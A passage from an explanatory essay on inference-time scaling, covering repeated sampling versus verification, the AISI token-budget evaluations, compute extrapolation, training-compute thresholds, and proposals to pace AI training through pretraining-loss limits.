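| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.17 | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by DeepSeek, the weakest model, solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o, for less than a third of the money. But DeepSeek's figure is coverage, which counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A user who didn't have those tests and picked one attempt at random would solve about 16% of the issues, the same as with a single attempt and fewer than with either of the expensive models. The totals also leave out the cost of running the tests.

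A small model isn't always the better buy, even with a perfect verifier. Brown and colleagues also compared Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights at equal amounts of computation. The small model had higher coverage on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F-MATH at every budget, but the large one was almost always better on CodeContests. A price cut for one of the models could by itself change which is the better buy for a given task.

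### What does not get cheaper at this rate

Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at a problem for $1 each, and an expert charges $50 to read each of the 10 that pass an automatic check. The total is $600. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $510. If the user still spends $100 on attempts, the system can make 1,000 of them. At the same pass rate, 100 pass and the expert's bill rises from $500 to $5,000.

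Better automatic checking helps more here than cheaper attempts do, but in the earlier example with OSVerify, the expert still reads about 23 proofs for each valid one. At a day per proof, that is more than a month of working days, regardless of the token price.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the same kind of limit for AI research as a whole. In this model, research combines tasks that AI can do with tasks that only people can do. If L is the number of researchers and h is the share of tasks that only people can do, then research output can't exceed

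L·h^(−1/(1−σ))

even if inference is free. Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks can raise output at most about sixfold. The value of σ is uncertain, and with σ = 0, meaning that no task can make up for another, the limit would be twofold.

Slow tests cause a similar problem. If a project's test suite takes ten minutes, testing 1,000 attempts takes 167 hours of machine time. A user can spread the tests over many machines, but has to pay for those machines as well as for the model. When p is low, running a few quick tests first and the full suite only on attempts that pass them would cut most of this cost.

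Physical experiments are harder to scale up. A laboratory that can test 20 compounds a week is limited to 20 whether a model proposes a hundred or a hundred thousand. Proposals beyond the first 20 help only if some cheaper check can pick out the best 20 to test.

Waiting time matters most for refinement loops and long agent runs, because their steps must run one after another. Speeding up those steps costs extra. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generated text about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price.

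Newer chips have made speed less expensive. Raising the speed from 54 to 100 tokens per second multiplies the cost of running DeepSeek R1 by 3.7 on an H100 but by only 1.3 on a GB200 NVL72. Even at 100 tokens per second, an agent that has to write a million tokens in sequence needs almost three hours, plus the time its tools and tests take to run.

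## Does freezing the weights freeze the capability?

Regulators and developers often judge a model once, around the time of its release. The weights may never change after that, but users can go on to spend far more on each problem than the testers did. The argument that a frozen model can still become more capable has three premises:

1. With a larger budget, the same model solves more problems.
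2. For the tasks that matter, some check can pick out the successes.
3. The larger budgets become affordable.

If all three are true, a model may later perform above the level testers measured at release, although nobody has retrained it. People who relied on that test would have had a number that was too low, even if the ability was there all along and the test missed it.

### The same weights with more tokens

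In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a broad test of the first premise, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks and allowed each attempt between 5 and 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right.

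The table compares these budgets with the ones testers usually allow. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
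| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget rose by little more than a third. All six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and it varied widely between models.

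McFadyen and colleagues also used results from two cybersecurity evaluations. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other evaluation, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. On the hacking puzzles, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models of the time, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks generally take more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may fail only because it ran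 out of tokens.

Newer models gained more from large budgets. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the growth rate of the best models' time horizons rose by about 60%. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks on all six benchmarks they compared, and solved them more consistently on five. The newer models' token savings were less regular. A low-budget test therefore tends to underestimate a new model's capability by more than it underestimated the previous model's, although AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

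### Longer attempts and repeated ones

Those gains came from making single attempts longer. McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the effect of splitting the same total budget into ten shorter, independent attempts. Coverage on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% with one attempt to 60.6% with ten. On HealthBench it rose from 50.1% to 78.4%, even though longer attempts had hardly helped there. The gain was about six points on TerminalBench and about three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

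Part of the contrast on HealthBench arises because the first measure was an average score and the second was the chance that at least one answer would reach a fixed score. Ten varied answers have ten chances to reach that score even if their average stays the same, but this doesn't help a patient who can't tell which answer is best.

Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only above 23 million.

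Newer models also gained less from splitting their token budget across short attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Each short attempt had only a tenth of the tokens, so this doesn't mean that repetition has stopped working for these models. But testers who measure only short attempts will increasingly miss what a model can do in a long one.

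### Beyond the amounts used in training

Training may affect how many tokens a model can usefully use in a single attempt. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two cases for a model trained to reason with up to 100,000 tokens per task. In the first, extra tokens after training help only up to about 100,000. In the second, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*, the model keeps improving with a million or more.

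A few unusually long training tasks shouldn't change the result, so Tillman defines the training limit N by share of computation. Tasks that used at most N each account for 99% of the computation spent in training. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N:

- the *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising
- the *slope* compares the rise beyond N with the rise before it

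If f is the curve fitted to results below N, the slope p at a larger amount of computation C satisfies

performance at C = f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 50% at N = 100,000 tokens, and its score had been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Continuing the curve to 10 million tokens gives 70%. If the model actually scores 60% there, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. If it improves no further after that, the ceiling is 100, because 10 million tokens is 100 times N.

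Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gained little or nothing beyond N, and that developers learned to get past this limit only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Getting past it is probably easiest in mathematics and computer security, where a model can recognise small advances. Outsiders can't measure the ceiling because they don't know N. The AISI curves are good evidence that longer attempts help, but they therefore don't show whether the models went beyond what they had practised.

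A model with no compute extrapolation can still gain from repeated attempts. If R1 stops benefiting from a longer chain of thought, a user can sample a thousand chains of ordinary length and check the answers. Tillman also expects better handling of long contexts and larger teams of agents to raise the limit on performance. Some of those improvements will be in the program around the model, so they could help a model whose weights are years old.

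### When nothing can pick out the success

The second premise is weaker. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one. Their scores are therefore closer to coverage than to verified success, and a user without a reliable verifier would see a lower success rate.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Even the lower figure includes credit for right answers that the model later abandoned. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. This scoring change made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

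The premise holds best for software, mathematics and parts of computer security. These fields include some of the abilities that most worry safety testers, such as writing exploits, which an attacker can run to see whether they work. The premise holds much less well for medical opinions and business strategies, which can sound just as convincing when they are wrong.

Delayed feedback also limits the gain. If a company can test only ten drug candidates a year and each has a 1% chance of working, its chance of at least one success that year is 9.6%, however many candidates the model proposes.

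### Tasks that allow one try

Sometimes a failed try prevents any further ones, as when a burglar sets off an alarm. A model that succeeds on 1% of tries but gets only one has a 1% chance of succeeding, even though it would probably succeed at least once in a hundred tries.

Many real tasks fall between one try and unlimited tries. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and h the chance that a failed try ends the whole effort. With unlimited time and money, the chance of eventual success is

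p / (p + (1 − p)h)

With p = 1%, the chance of eventually succeeding is 1% if every failure is final, 9% if one failure in ten is, and 50% if one in a hundred is. The formula has the same form as the one for the precision ceiling, with final failures in place of accepted wrong answers. Using less compute per try doesn't raise this chance.

Rehearsal can get around the limit on one-try tasks. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can fail a thousand times in private and use only the method that worked. If a method that works on the copy has a 60% chance of working on the real system, the attacker's chance is close to 60%, even if a single unrehearsed try would succeed only 1% of the time. A negotiator can't rehearse this way because they have no copy of the other side. Longer attempts can also help with a one-try task, because the model can plan and check its work before doing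 anything irreversible.

So the second premise fails for tasks that can't be checked, rehearsed or retried, except to the extent that more thinking improves the first try. Such tasks make up much of what people do at work, but little of programming or mathematics.

### Who would pay for it

The third premise depends less on falling prices than one might expect. Prices for an unchanged model fall slowly and sometimes rise, but many users can already afford much more than testers usually spend. If tokens cost $1 per million on average, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the cost of an attempt from $2.50 to $50, which is still far less than an expert would charge for several hours of work.

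Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes two ways inference bills can rise. A model may cost more per task because it takes on tasks that would also cost more to give to a person, or it may cost more as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second kind of increase could make the model uneconomic.

More computation is also becoming available for such work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

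One objection is that many budgets are already close to the level where increasing them stops helping. This seems right for longer attempts on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but a plateau depends on the method as well as the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, coverage rose more when the budget was split across attempts than when it was nearly doubled, and someone may yet write a program that uses the same model better.

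A stronger objection is that people with money will spend it on newer models, which are improving quickly. Pretraining is the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers measure it by its loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. A user choosing between a hundred attempts by last year's model and one by this year's will often do better with the new one.

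That is a good reason to expect few companies to run old models on huge budgets. It doesn't apply to someone who has only an old model, such as a group that downloaded open weights and can't get anything better. It also wouldn't apply if everyone agreed to halt training, because there would be no newer model to spend the money on.

### How much training a search replaces

If extra inference can stand in for extra training, people writing rules about training need to know how much inference replaces a given amount of training. Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (July 2023) gave an early estimate. According to the summary in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer can cut training computation by about nine-tenths by using 10 to 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference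 and Training* quotes the report's warning that the rate varies too much between techniques and fields for precise numbers.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023). For each method, they estimated how many times more training computation would bring the same improvement. The estimate was more than five times for most methods and more than twenty times for some. But some of the methods include fine-tuning, so not all the figures apply to fixed weights. The researchers also based their estimates on published results, not their own experiments.

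Later evidence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares models that reached the same score on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 arithmetic operations needed 111,300 inference tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which doesn't match its token counts. Inference computation probably rises less than 14-fold, because a model trained with a tenth of the computation is usually smaller and needs less arithmetic per token.

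The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule in February 2025, in an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the rule is

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Multiplying inference computation by g is equivalent to multiplying pretraining computation by g^0.7. Ten times as much inference is therefore equivalent to about five times as much pretraining, and a hundred times as much to about 25 times. By the essay's estimate, pretraining computation grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so a hundredfold increase in inference was equivalent to about two years of growth.

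The 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1, which is based partly on a study of board games. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. The trade also varies by problem. In the comparison by Snell and colleagues, extra inference couldn't replace training on problems that the smaller model never solved.

### Rules based on training computation

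Some laws identify potentially dangerous models by how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26. Ord's essay gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds. The formula implies that, with 10,000 times the usual inference, this model would match one trained with 10^26.8 operations, which is above both. It would need about 27 times the usual inference to match a model trained at the EU threshold.

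Ord acknowledges that many techniques available in early 2025 levelled off long before a 10,000-fold increase. Heavy use of inference also limits how widely anyone can deploy a model. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A training threshold is therefore still some guide to what a model can do for millions of ordinary users, but a much weaker guide to what a well-funded group could do with the model on a few important tasks.

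The essay gives a rough calculation of how much computation such a group could use to answer a question. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. Answering d questions with I tokens each takes roughly d × N × I. With D = 10^13, about right for a model like GPT-4, someone with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before answering it took as much computation as training. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, around 1% of that.

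Lawmakers could add inference to the threshold, but the rule would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from long inference. This would cover more of the relevant models but make the rule more complicated.

Ord later argued more broadly, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that the growth of pretraining had stalled and that models were improving mainly because they used more computation per answer. Part of the evidence is a pair of OpenAI charts of accuracy on AIME problems. A hundred times as much inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

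Epoch AI replied that these slopes come from a few data points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and that such trends are often sensitive to details. OpenAI's newer figures support Ord's account of the stall up to late 2025 but not after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Reinforcement learning changed the weights throughout, so even progress without better pretraining was not progress with fixed weights.

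### One test at release

A test at release has a similar weakness to a training threshold, but the test is easier to fix. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, along with how many submissions the model could make and what feedback it got. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

The largest budget should reflect what the most determined user might spend while people still rely on the result. Suppose testers can afford $100 per task, a well-funded attacker could spend $10,000, and the price of inference on the same weights will fall to a third while the model is in use. The testers then need to know how the model would do with 300 times as much inference as their $100 buys now.

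Evaluators can partly forecast the gains from repeated attempts using runs that use less compute. Forecasting the gains from longer single attempts is less developed, and AISI lists it as an open problem. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that increasing them further no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

Even a carefully measured curve describes only the methods the testers tried. Davidson and colleagues note that many people could improve a model after its release, so a regulator can't simply ask the developer to report every improvement. Retesting an old model when a much better method appears would catch some of these gains. If the model's weights are public, though, the regulator could warn people but couldn't withdraw the model.

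### Halting training

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that developers should measure progress by this loss and use it in shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so their losses per token aren't comparable.

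A limit on pretraining doesn't restrict the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response, stresses that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how much this leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

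Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods that they aren't allowed to use, and to catch up quickly if the perplexity limit ends. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and others could add to it.

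Stopping all training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, would prevent those gains, but users could still run the existing models more. Suppose computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, all of the growth goes to inference, and people attempt the same number of tasks. By Ord's rule, this would be like multiplying pretraining by 2.6^0.7, or about 1.95, each year. After five years, the models would perform as if they had had 28 times as much pretraining, if the rule still held over that range and some check could recognise the successes.

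That is much slower than the fivefold yearly growth in pretraining from 2020 to 2024, which over five years would be a factor of about 3,100, before any gain from better methods. A halt would therefore slow progress a great deal, but it couldn't reliably keep AI below a fixed level on its own. That would also require limiting the growth of computing capacity, or how much of it anyone can use on one task.

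Some proposals to slow training would immediately free computation for inference. In an example from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company cuts the share of its computation that goes to research on more capable AI from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, a 2.7-fold increase. If the whole increase went into more computation per task, it would be equivalent to about doubling pretraining under Ord's rule, but much of it would probably go to serving more customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that their plan, with a 15% cap from January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. The gain to customers from extra inference seems small by comparison.

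### Training on what search finds

Developers can also use extra inference to produce training data. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of Ord's analysis, calls this inference during training, as opposed to inference at deployment. Training a model on this data changes its weights, so it is no longer a fixed-weight case.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, repeatedly improved its network by training it on the results of search. In each round, the current network played 25,000 games against itself using Monte Carlo tree search. The network then learned to predict the moves that the search ranked highest and the winner of each game. The improved network guided a better search in the next round.

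After 40 days the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The final network without any search was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Search therefore greatly improved play with the weights fixed, but repeated training had also enabled the network to play at a professional level without search.

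Ord says it is not at all clear that the same loop would work for language models. The gains might level off quickly, or each round might take too long. The loop would be easiest where a program such as Lean can check the results, because the developer can then train only on successes. A model trained this way might find in one attempt a proof that took the old model a thousand attempts, and with a thousand attempts of its own it could find harder proofs.

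Such training can be cheap, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A halt that covered only the largest training runs would still let developers repeat this loop.
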